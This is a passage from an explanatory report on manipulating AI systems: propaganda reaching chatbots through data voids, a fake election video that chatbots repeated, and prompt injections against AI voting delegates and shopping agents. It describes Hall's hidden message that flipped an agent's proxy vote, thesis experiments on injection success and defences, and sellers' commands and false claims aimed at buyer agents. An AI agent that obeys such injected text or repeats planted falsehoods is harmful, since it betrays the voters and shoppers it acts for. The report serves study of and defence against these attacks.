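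The scoring also matters, though less. In 20 answers that Alyukov and colleagues counted as harmless, the chatbot cited a Pravda site and described its claim as unverified or as one side of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard might have marked many of these as failures. Counting all 20 as failures would raise the rate from 5% to about 10%, still far below 33%.

Three of the 13 questions were about well-known falsehoods that chatbots handle easily, but even if every failure came from the other ten, the failure rate on those would be under 7%. Timing may have mattered more than the choice of claims. By the time Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's claims, a chatbot that searched the web could have found NewsGuard's report calling them false.

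The figures for links differ much less than the figures for failures. Only 56 of the 450 chatbot answers in NewsGuard's audit linked to the Pravda network, so at least 95 of the 151 failures did not. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so some answers without links may still have drawn on the network. But the network copies claims that also circulate elsewhere, so a chatbot can repeat one without drawing on a Pravda site. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but its audit found links to 92 of them.

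### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of what they saw to data voids, which are questions with little reliable material about them. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines, but it also applies to any chatbot that searches before it answers.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia. A search index looks for pages that match those details. Because the story is false, reporters are unlikely to have written about it, so the closest matches are the pages where it originated and those that copied it. But a question about whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine matches thousands of news articles and many fact-checks, so the search is unlikely to return the few propaganda pages.

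The results fit this explanation. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site, compared with 34 of the 320 answers about narrow ones. But the 416 answers came from only 13 questions asked repeatedly, which makes the evidence weaker than it may appear. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 citations, and on three questions it cited the network all eight times it was asked, so much of the result depends on how one product handled a few subjects.

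The researchers treat data voids and grooming as competing explanations, and argue that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions. This is doubtful, because someone trying to steer chatbots would do best where there was least competition from other sources, and planted training data would probably also have its largest effect on obscure subjects. The two explanations are also compatible, since data voids explain where chatbots fail and grooming is a theory about what the publisher wanted.

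Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument about intent. The network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a campaign looking for voids would choose its subjects more carefully. It may be filling some of them by accident because it publishes so much, but a user who gets a false answer is misled either way.

### Russian sources beyond the Pravda network

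Chatbots can also pick up Russian propaganda from better-known outlets. In the ISD study *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, such as RT or a site tied to Russian intelligence. Only two links went to the Pravda network.

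As in NewsGuard's audit, each subject had three kinds of question, but here the results for each kind are reported separately. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to "malicious" ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion. One malicious question asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A user who asks for one side's evidence and gets it has not been misled in the same way as a user who asks a neutral question and gets Russian state sources.

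These percentages measure citations, not false statements. An answer about obstacles to peace might reasonably cite the Russian government for its own position. Citations whose origin users couldn't see were more troubling. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an English article from RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. The European Union has sanctioned RT, but a filter that blocked only RT's own address would have missed this copy.

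The language of the question made little difference. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in French and German, a gap that could easily be chance. All five languages have a large independent press, so the test doesn't show what happens in languages with few reliable sources.

### Do chatbots do worse than search engines?

Someone who asks a chatbot that repeats propaganda a quarter of the time might otherwise have found the same propaganda through a search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* compared chatbots with search engines in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each one, and put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

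The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six challenged the premise. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter therefore includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. In one muddled answer, Meta AI said that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The claim came from a Russian video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI warned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

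When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the narrative at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Search engines failed more often than chatbots, even though one good link among several bad ones was enough for them to pass.

The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the narratives overall, but failed completely more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives they covered, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

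The 33% in NewsGuard's audit of March 2025 isn't comparable with the later figure of about a quarter, so the fall doesn't show progress. The later test used no malign prompts, covered propaganda from three countries, and was only in English. The language matters because Waight and colleagues found that where governments control the media, models describe those governments more favourably in their countries' own languages.

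NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of every narrative in the test, so the result provides little evidence of how chatbots handle falsehoods that nobody has investigated yet.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually abusing him at school in 2012. The accusation was false. Talarico had taught at the school, and the account used a real former pupil's name. Lead Stories reached the former pupil by phone the next day (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student*, 2026). He said he wasn't the man in the video, that it was "very bad AI", and that Talarico had never abused him.

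More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence. The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. In 2024, the group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, reports that similar videos targeted two Democratic Senate candidates.

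Almost 24 hours after the post, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. The question is hard because a bare "yes" would be literally true even though the accusation was fabricated. A useful answer would have said that the only source was an unverified video from an unknown account.

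One day is far too short for the claim to have entered through training, so the products almost certainly got it through retrieval. New text can reach a chatbot's answer in minutes, but a rebuttal takes longer because a reporter has to find the real person, call the campaign and examine the video. A careful editor may also hesitate to mention an unproven accusation at all. On 21 October, Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for the story and found no reports of it from established outlets, so the subject was a data void during those hours.

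The case also weakens Google's reply that such questions are rare. Hardly anyone would have asked about Talarico and a former pupil on 19 October. The video gave hundreds of thousands of people a reason to ask before chatbots could find anything reliable. Alyukov and colleagues argue that users seldom encounter propaganda because it takes a very specific question, a poorly covered subject and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards all at once. A widely shared fake creates the first two conditions by itself.

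The lack of a rebuttal affected products from two competing companies at once. In the model of joint failure, $r$ is therefore likely to be high in the first hours after a false story appears, and to fall later as some products retrieve the fact-checks before others.

Brandt says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. The group used the same method against Walz, and a video on X is an obvious way to reach people directly. Having chatbots repeat the material may have been a bonus. The repetition could still do harm, because someone who distrusts an anonymous account on X might ask a chatbot to check what it says.

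### How large is the effect now?

The Pravda network has had almost no measured effect on chatbots' answers to ordinary questions about well-covered subjects. When asked about narrow claims that its sites and others have spread, chatbots still give false or muddled answers fairly often, perhaps a quarter of the time in English. Nobody outside the chatbot companies knows how many people ask such questions, so we can't use these rates to estimate how many people are misled.

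Asking a chatbot instead of using a search engine probably lowers the risk of seeing only the false version. AI summaries are a bigger concern because they performed worse in NPR's test and reach many people who would never ask a chatbot about politics.

The danger is probably greatest with breaking news close to an election, but the evidence there is a single well-documented case, so the failure rate is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to find many fabricated stories as they appeared and ask each chatbot the same neutral question about a story every hour until the answers changed. Both the share of false answers and the time to correction would matter, because a voter who has already cast an early ballot can't change it after the chatbot corrects its answer.

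## Can an AI delegate be turned against the person it votes for?

A delegate has to understand both the measure and the person it votes for. Planted web pages and propaganda can mislead it about the measure, but it can misjudge the person without any attacker's help. Frequent mistakes also make attacks harder to notice, because if a delegate is often wrong, its owner has little reason to suspect an attack when it is wrong again.

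### How well do delegates know their owners?

César Hidalgo, who proposed software delegates in 2018, later helped test whether language models could serve as delegates. The test forms the first chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then gave the models characteristics of each remaining volunteer, such as age, sex, education and political leaning, and had them predict that person's choices.

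The best model was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a simple rule that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's policies and right-wing ones always choose Bolsonaro's. When both policies came from the same candidate, so party loyalty couldn't help, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

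The models were given no earlier choices by the person they were predicting, so they would make identical predictions for two volunteers with the same description. The result shows that a model can improve on party labels, but not that it can learn one person's views. The models were more accurate for left-leaning and college-educated volunteers than for others. A current model that had interviewed its owner would probably do better. But Californians faced 14 propositions this November, according to Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). If a yes-or-no vote is as hard to predict as a choice between two policies, even 76.7% accuracy would mean about three wrong votes.

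A delegate may also depart from its owner's views by design. Political theorists distinguish representatives who vote as their constituents would from "trustees", who vote for what they judge to be their constituents' interests. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, and then had four models vote for them in both roles. In one version of the trustee role, the model scored how good a yes vote would be for the voter in each of six five-year periods, did the same for a no vote, and chose the option with the larger total:

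$$U_{\text{yes}} = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t\, u_{\text{yes},t}$$

Here $u_{\text{yes},t}$ is the score for period $t$, from 0 to 100. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

On contested subjects, giving the long term more weight moved the votes towards the model's default, the answer it gave without a description of a voter. Agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The votes of Republican and low-income profiles changed most. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' position. The models' defaults already matched that position, so the improvement could come from better judgment or from the same shift towards the default.

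Because the voters were fictional, the study can't show which role serves real people better. But it suggests that a model's own leanings affect its vote more when it is asked "What would be best for me?" than when it is asked "What would I choose?" An attacker who poisons training data would try to change those leanings. The trustee role is easier to defend when an owner's interests can be measured, as shareholders' interests partly can. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) reports that when shareholders voted as a machine-learning model advised, the company's abnormal share returns were about one percentage point higher than when they didn't.

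### The Hungarian test

General assistants did much worse in a real campaign. In March 2026, a few weeks before Hungary's election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe gave the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini lists of political views and asked whom to vote for. Each list exactly matched one party's positions on Voksmonitor, a Hungarian site that matches voters to parties. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gives results for the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza, with ten answers for each combination of chatbot and party.

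| Views in the prompt | Chatbot | Answers that put the matching party first | Answers that mentioned Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | ChatGPT | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fidesz | Gemini | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tisza | ChatGPT | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Tisza | Gemini | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When given Tisza's views, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match in half of its answers, although polls gave that party no significant chance of entering parliament. Both chatbots kept discussing parties that weren't running, so outdated information is a likely cause. When asked for percentages, ChatGPT matched the same Fidesz views to the small party MSZP at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. Liberties calls these results preliminary, and ten answers per combination is a small sample, but a gap between ten out of ten and one out of ten is too large to be chance.

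### Why an unreliable delegate hides an attack

Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the chatbots in Hungary. But if someone had, a Tisza supporter whom ChatGPT directed to the Democratic Coalition would have seen much the same answer.

Random variation makes small attacks especially hard to find. Suppose an agent normally recommends a yes vote in a share $p_1$ of its answers, and an attack changes this to $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly this many answers with the attack and the same number without it:

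$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If the attack raises the agent's share of yes answers from 50% to 60%, $n$ is about 384. If the agent is steadier and the attack lowers its share from 98% to 88%, $n$ is about 98. A voter who asks once can't detect either change.

Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026) asked four chatbots how to vote in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025, repeating identical questions at different times and from different places. In 38% of the contests, at least one chatbot changed its recommendation, according to their study for the communications consultancy Kekst CNC, *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*.

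The tester also needs a version without the manipulation for comparison. This is easy to make when the manipulation is a planted web page, because the tester can remove the page. If the sponsors of a ballot measure wrote the manipulation into its text, no clean version exists, so the tester has to write one and defend it as neutral.

### Hall's two delegates

A delegate can understand its owner well and still vote against him. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Andrew Hall, whose trial with ISS's voting principles showed how much an operator's wording matters, describes building an agent to represent himself. With Claude's help, he wrote down his views on corporate governance. He favours transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He tested the agent on a politically charged shareholder proposal for Microsoft to publish a report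 on how its AI might endanger human rights. The agent advised him to vote no, for the same reasons he would have given.

Hall then added a message to the proposal, invisible to people but readable by the model. The message falsely claimed that large investors and both main proxy advisers supported the proposal, and told the agent to vote yes. The agent changed its advice to yes. He says he took about ten minutes to work out how to do this, although newer models often detect hidden text and flag it as a problem.

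Hall thinks the agent changed its advice because it accepted the false endorsements. That is plausible, but the message also contained a direct command, and he doesn't report testing the two separately. The difference matters for defence because an agent could learn to ignore commands in a proposal and still accept a false statement about who supports it.

Hall's second agent followed ISS's principles instead of his own and was harder to fool. Various rewordings changed the advice of a model without those principles, but the ISS agent resisted most of them. The exception was a proposal that Disney publish a quantitative report on its diversity programmes. ISS had opposed it, and so did the agent at first, on the grounds that it interfered with day-to-day management. Hall then added a visible section describing the subject as a priority for institutional investors and stating that major asset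 managers had backed such ideas, and the agent supported the proposal. He concedes that this section would look out of place in a real proposal.

Both successful attacks made claims about who supported the proposal, and chatbots seem to weigh such claims heavily. In the contests Estin and colleagues studied, the chatbots mentioned support from proxy advisers in 71% of their recommendations for a company's board and 58% of those for its challengers. A false endorsement therefore imitates evidence the models already use. An agent could check what ISS had recommended, but only after ISS published its advice.

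The ISS agent matched ISS on over 90% of 35 proposals, but this probably overstates how closely it follows ISS. Hall got this result "with the right prompt", and if he adjusted the instructions on the same 35 proposals, the agent would likely do worse on new ones. In *Beyond Bias*, a larger study of proposals from 2009 to 2021, Lee and Souther (2026) gave a Meta model the published ISS guidelines and both sides' arguments, and it matched ISS 75% of the time. Without the guidelines, it still matched 71.7% of the time, so most of the agreement came from the arguments or from what the model had already learned. Agreement was lowest where the guidelines call for case-by-case judgment.

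Some of these disagreements may reflect badly on ISS. Lee and Souther found that when a company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant, ISS was more likely to oppose a proposal that the model supported. They can't show that the consultants caused this, but it fits the long-standing complaint that companies can influence human advisers. A fair comparison would consider that people can lobby advisers as well as trick AI delegates.

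Hall's own experiment is too informal to settle that comparison. One person tried one hidden message on one proposal, did not report how many attempts failed, and used models that have since been replaced. The experiment shows that such attacks could work, but not how often they do.

### How often does an injection work?

The third chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis measures how often injection attacks succeed in a related task, where a model writes a statement on behalf of a group. It uses data from a 2023 experiment in which small groups of people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and a language model drafted a statement of their common view. For the thesis, the researchers took 62 of these questions, replaced one person's opinion with an injection, and had seven small models write the statements again. They counted only cases where the model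 had correctly reflected the majority before the attack.

| Aim of the injection | Statement before the attack | Share that moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Support the policy | Ambiguous | 79.2% |
| Support the policy | Against | 58% |
| Oppose the policy | Ambiguous | 49.2% |
| Oppose the policy | In favour | 35.3% |

Attacks worked best when opinion was evenly divided, which is also when a false result would do the most harm. But some of these changes may not come from a flaw in the model. Replacing one opinion in a group of five also changes the balance of opinion, so an honest participant who argued for the attacker's side could have tipped a close group too. The researchers could have separated the two effects by putting an ordinary opinion in the same place and comparing the results.

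Of the five kinds of rhetoric used in the injections, direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible changed more statements than emotional appeals, false authority and invented statistics. This makes it a little more likely that the command in Hall's hidden message contributed to its effect. It also suggests that the models failed more at separating participants' opinions from the operator's instructions than at resisting persuasion. In nearly every model, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties, so the same weakness could help some political causes more than others.

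### What the defences gained

The researchers then added three defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. Without them, 57.9% of its statements took the wrong position under attack. A detector that deleted suspicious opinions reduced this to 47.7%. Replacing each remaining opinion with a label for its position and a short list of reasons lowered the rate to 41.6%. Finally, they trained the model to count the positions and apply a majority rule before writing the statement, which cut the rate to 20.2%.

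Adding the detector cut the error rate by only ten points, to 47.7%, even though it caught 99.3% of the injections and deleted no genuine opinions. The few attacks it missed can't explain the remaining errors. The model probably often got the majority wrong even when given only honest opinions, since untrained models did badly at this kind of counting, according to the thesis. Much of the final improvement therefore probably came from making the model more reliable in general. An agent that used a calculator to count the positions, without the extra training, got the error rate down to 29.6%.

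The defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when nobody attacked, though some of those changes may have been corrections. The 99.3% figure comes only from tests against attacks written in ordinary language, which weren't designed to avoid detection. Gudiño-Rosero warns that once a detector is public, attackers can study it and write messages that get past it.

### AI representatives in practice

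Habermolt is a public website where people can send AI agents to deliberate for them. Each agent interviews its owner, saves what it learns to memory, and can then join discussions on its own. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank one another's proposals to choose a winner. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

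The agents tended to sound alike. The researchers scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with 1 meaning identical in content. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing their owners about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Agents with longer records of their owners were no more distinctive. The comparison between memory and interviews is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and the people interviewed may already have had more distinct views.

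Owners rarely checked what their agents had written. Of 91 people who had contributed through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised an opinion, although the site emailed them about the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys conclude that an agent whose owner never corrects it comes to reflect the company that built its model. They add that an agent can shape its owner's view by which questions it asks. A parent may lean towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

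Nobody tested attacks on Habermolt, but its agents can read every opinion in a discussion, so a prompt injection in one opinion could reach all of them. Low and Duys also acknowledge that one person could send several agents to influence the result.

The case for AI delegates is stronger in shareholder voting because so few small investors take part. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible investors in a pilot by the fund manager Vanguard chose a policy for how the fund should vote their shares. The paper proposes giving each investor an agent that votes for them, explains its votes and learns from corrections, though Habermolt's experience suggests that few would correct it. The paper contains no experiment. It calls such agents "incorruptible", which is hard to reconcile with Hall's results, but it later lists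 manipulation among the risks. Large institutions are adopting AI voting anyway. Teneo's *A Proxy Odyssey* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo has followed JPMorgan with its own AI voting platform.

### Will people draft ballot measures for AI readers?

Hall imagines a California housing measure in 2028, when 40% of voters use AI to help them decide. Its sponsors test drafts on the major models and fill the opening section with phrases the models associate with good housing policy. They also frame the opposing arguments so the models give them little weight. The measure passes, and nobody can tell whether the voters or their agents chose it.

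Voters have reason to hand these texts to a machine, since this year's statewide measures are hard to read on average, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *2026 ballot measures are written at a graduate-school reading level, report finds* (2026). But the sponsors' wording matters only if the agent reads it and gives it more weight than news coverage, endorsements and official summaries. Agents that use fewer outside sources are probably more exposed to it. For example, *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested a chatbot that gave Californians official information on three measures in 2024. Limiting an agent to official documents protects it from planted websites but makes the measure's own wording a larger part of what it reads.

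Sponsors don't control all of that official material. In California, the attorney general writes the title and summary that voters see on the ballot. Trevellyan (2026), in *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition*, reports that supporters of this year's Proposition 39 accused the attorney general of changing its language to mislead voters, which the office denied. Opponents write their arguments for the state's voter guide, so Hall's sponsors couldn't word those. The sponsors would control the text of the law, including its opening statement of purpose, but courts may later have to interpret any phrase they add to influence a model.

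Timing is a bigger obstacle. Sponsors have to settle the text before they collect signatures, many months before the vote, and AI companies may replace their models several times in between. A phrase that works in testing would also have to work on later models and on several companies' products. General tendencies, such as relying on endorsements, are more likely to last that long than a quirk of one model. Hall's ISS agent resisted most rewordings, so sponsors may not find a phrase that works at all.

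Nobody has yet documented a ballot measure that its sponsors tuned in this way. The closest cases come from company elections, where both sides can keep publishing until the vote. Estin and colleagues, at a consultancy, advise companies and activist investors to treat each chatbot as a separate proxy adviser and adapt their material to it. In their tests, press releases, including automated copies, made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, while leading business media made up 6%. They suggest studying whether companies should issue more releases to "flood the zone". However, they tested contests that were already over, so the chatbots could have found the results online, and the consultancy sells this kind of advice.

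Some companies are also paying to make their official documents easier for AI to read. Labrador's *Making Board Disclosures AI Legible* (2026) advertises such a service, and Labrador cites a July 2026 survey in which only 2% of institutional investors said they use no AI when reviewing company filings. Making a document readable is much milder than testing drafts until a model recommends a yes vote, but a company that does it already has most of what it needs to run such tests. The effect on votes may be small for now. *Say-on-Pay* (2026), which summarizes a pay consultancy's analysis, predicts no dramatic change soon in how investors vote on executives' pay.

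Teneo warns that as investors move to private AI systems, companies will no longer know how those investors are likely to vote. The same secrecy would make it harder to test an attack beforehand. One of the researchers behind *Beyond Bias* has taken the opposite approach with *Pilot Service*, a website that offers AI recommendations on shareholder proposals and discloses its prompt structure and model version. Shareholders can use those details to check its advice, and someone writing a proposal can use them to test drafts before submitting one.

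## Can sellers steer agents that shop for people?

Like the sponsors of a ballot measure, sellers write part of the text that the agent has to read. They can also change their prices or pay for a better position, and they can keep experimenting because shopping, unlike an election, has no final day.

A shopping agent usually works in two stages. It first retrieves a shortlist of products from a catalogue that may hold millions, then the model compares them and picks one. Amazon's Rufus, ChatGPT's shopping feature and Google's AI Mode all work roughly like this, as Affonso explains in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). The company that runs the shop decides which products reach the agent, in what order, and which carry a badge such as "Overall Pick". Sellers set the price and write the title and description. The agent can't choose a product that misses the shortlist,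 but most experiments begin with a shortlist the researchers made, so they measure only the second stage.

### A mock shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to study what determines which product an agent picks. Each page showed eight real products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The agent had to choose a good one for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, shuffling the products' positions and randomly changing their prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

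They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability that the agent picks product $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

The score $U_j$ adds up the effects of position, badges, price, rating, reviews and the product itself, so each effect can be expressed as an equivalent change in price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 to the score, and the price term is $-1.623$ times the logarithm of the price. A seller with the badge could multiply the price by $e^{1.060/1.623} \approx 1.92$, a rise of 92%, before the higher price cancelled the badge's effect.

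| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures are extrapolations, because the experiment rarely raised a product's price by more than about 80%. The effects on choice are still large. If all eight products were identical, Claude would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one second in the top row about 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column and Gemini the right half of the page, so no position suits every agent. If agents otherwise picked a product 10% of the time, the badge raised that to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini.

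A badge or a high rating can be evidence of quality, so an agent that trusts one isn't necessarily making a mistake. Other tests had a single right answer. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some models' explanations were that they had chosen the "standard" price, or that the discount was probably a display error.

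Telling Claude and GPT-4.1 to ignore position made no significant difference. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, and the agent's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top one. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing in the shop had changed. An update to a popular agent product could cause a similar drop for a real seller overnight.

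### One rewritten title

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by rewriting a product's title. They first ran 200 trials in each category, changing only the products' positions, to see how often each agent chose each product. They then picked one product at random and gave GPT-4.1, now acting for the seller, a picture of the page, the product's features and its competitors' sales. They asked it to rewrite the title without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. Finally, they repeated the 200 trials with the new title.

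The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But in three-quarters of the 24 combinations of category and agent, the change wasn't statistically significant. In the rest, the gains ranged from 9 points with Claude to 24 with Gemini, both for a phone cover. A desk mat whose new title put "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front gained 22 points with GPT-4.1, but about 5 with Claude and 2 with Gemini.

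Two hundred trials can't reliably detect small gains. The formula for the number of answers needed to detect an attack implies that a product's share would have to rise from 10% to about 20% for the trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, although reusing the same shuffles probably made smaller gains a little easier to detect. Some of the "failures" may therefore have been modest successes. The seller also had only one attempt, but a real seller could test dozens of titles and keep the best.

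Only one seller in each category had this help. If all eight rewrote their titles, they couldn't all gain share. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI search assistants recommended every product less often as more sellers used manipulative web pages.

### Are agents easier to sway than people?

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, reduced the choice to two products. Their software changes the text of a test shop's pages before the agent reads them. In some trials it added a line to one product, such as "This product is a best seller!", and in others it left both unchanged. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, using ten such lines and 50 pairs of products. For comparison, thirty people chose between the products in the original pairs.

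An added line raised a product's chance of being picked by 10 percentage points among people, 30 points for GPT-4.1 and 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4. But nine of the 17 models responded to the added lines less than people did, so the results don't support the paper's claim that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension it measured. The most striking results come from pairs with equal prices and ratings, where the agent had little else to base its choice on, and no people took that version of the test. GPT-5's increase was 53 points on those pairs and 13 points on ordinary ones. The difference between models and people is much clearer for ratings, where a higher score added 30 to 80 points for most models and about 5 for people.

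A sentence about the user could override all this. Expert recommendations lost nearly all their effect when the researchers told the agent that its user distrusted experts. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agent followed them almost every time, whatever the price or rating.

Choice rates also have a ceiling. If two sales lines each win 95% of trials, a researcher can't tell which is stronger. Buecheler and colleagues solved this by raising the price of the product with the added line until agents chose it only half the time. Let $S(g)$ be the share of trials in which the agent picks that product when it costs a fraction $g$ more than an otherwise identical rival. The value of the line is then

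$$\text{PE} = \inf\{g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

which is the smallest premium that cancels its advantage. In an audit of seven models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of trials at equal prices. Their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or from \$1.60 to \$21.40 on a pair of \$100 headphones.

These values are far smaller than those of the badge in the mock shop. The platform supplied that badge, which may be more credible than a seller's own boast. A price difference is also unusually easy to see when the products are identical. Even so, a line like "chosen by over 10,000 customers" takes almost no effort to type. It is useful if true, but the agents in this test had no way to check.

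### Do better models resist?

Obvious tricks work much less well on stronger models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which agents act for both buyers and businesses. A buyer's agent might look for a restaurant with a particular dish and outdoor seating, message several businesses, receive offers and pay for one. The researchers gave some businesses descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or commands addressed to the buyer's agent.

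Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but the most aggressive commands drew more than half of Gemini's payments in the restaurant market. Commands often led the older GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business.

GPT-4.1 ignored fake awards in one test but followed a simple "best seller" line in another. The buyer's request probably explains much of the difference. In the simulated market, buyers wanted specific dishes at the lowest price, so the agent had a standard for judging each offer. Cherep and colleagues mostly left the agent to guess what its user would like. Results from the mock shop also fit this explanation, because telling agents to put price first sharply reduced the value of the "Overall Pick" badge.

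Even when the buyer's request was clear, every model took the first offer it received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever took the third. A restaurant could therefore win business by replying quickly, without deceiving anyone or improving its food. The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models. The apparent conflict with the mock shop may be because the agent here had to contact businesses before buying, so the order in which offers arrived mattered instead of the order on the page.

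Nobody seems to have repeated the mock-shop study on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest test is *Advertising to Agents* (2026), in which models chose between software tools by their listings. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini picked the first one 97% of the time, while a Claude model picked the second 79% of the time. In every trial of one task that needed broad coverage, GPT-5.4-mini also chose a tool with a more persuasive listing, although that tool returned only ten results. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so larger ones may do better, but position bias didn't disappear with the models of 2025.

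### What if the platform profits too?

A platform could in principle protect buyers by ranking products on quality. Affonso simulated what happens when it earns money from sellers who want better positions. The simulated shop has six sellers, one platform and one agent, and the agent is a formula, not a language model:

$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

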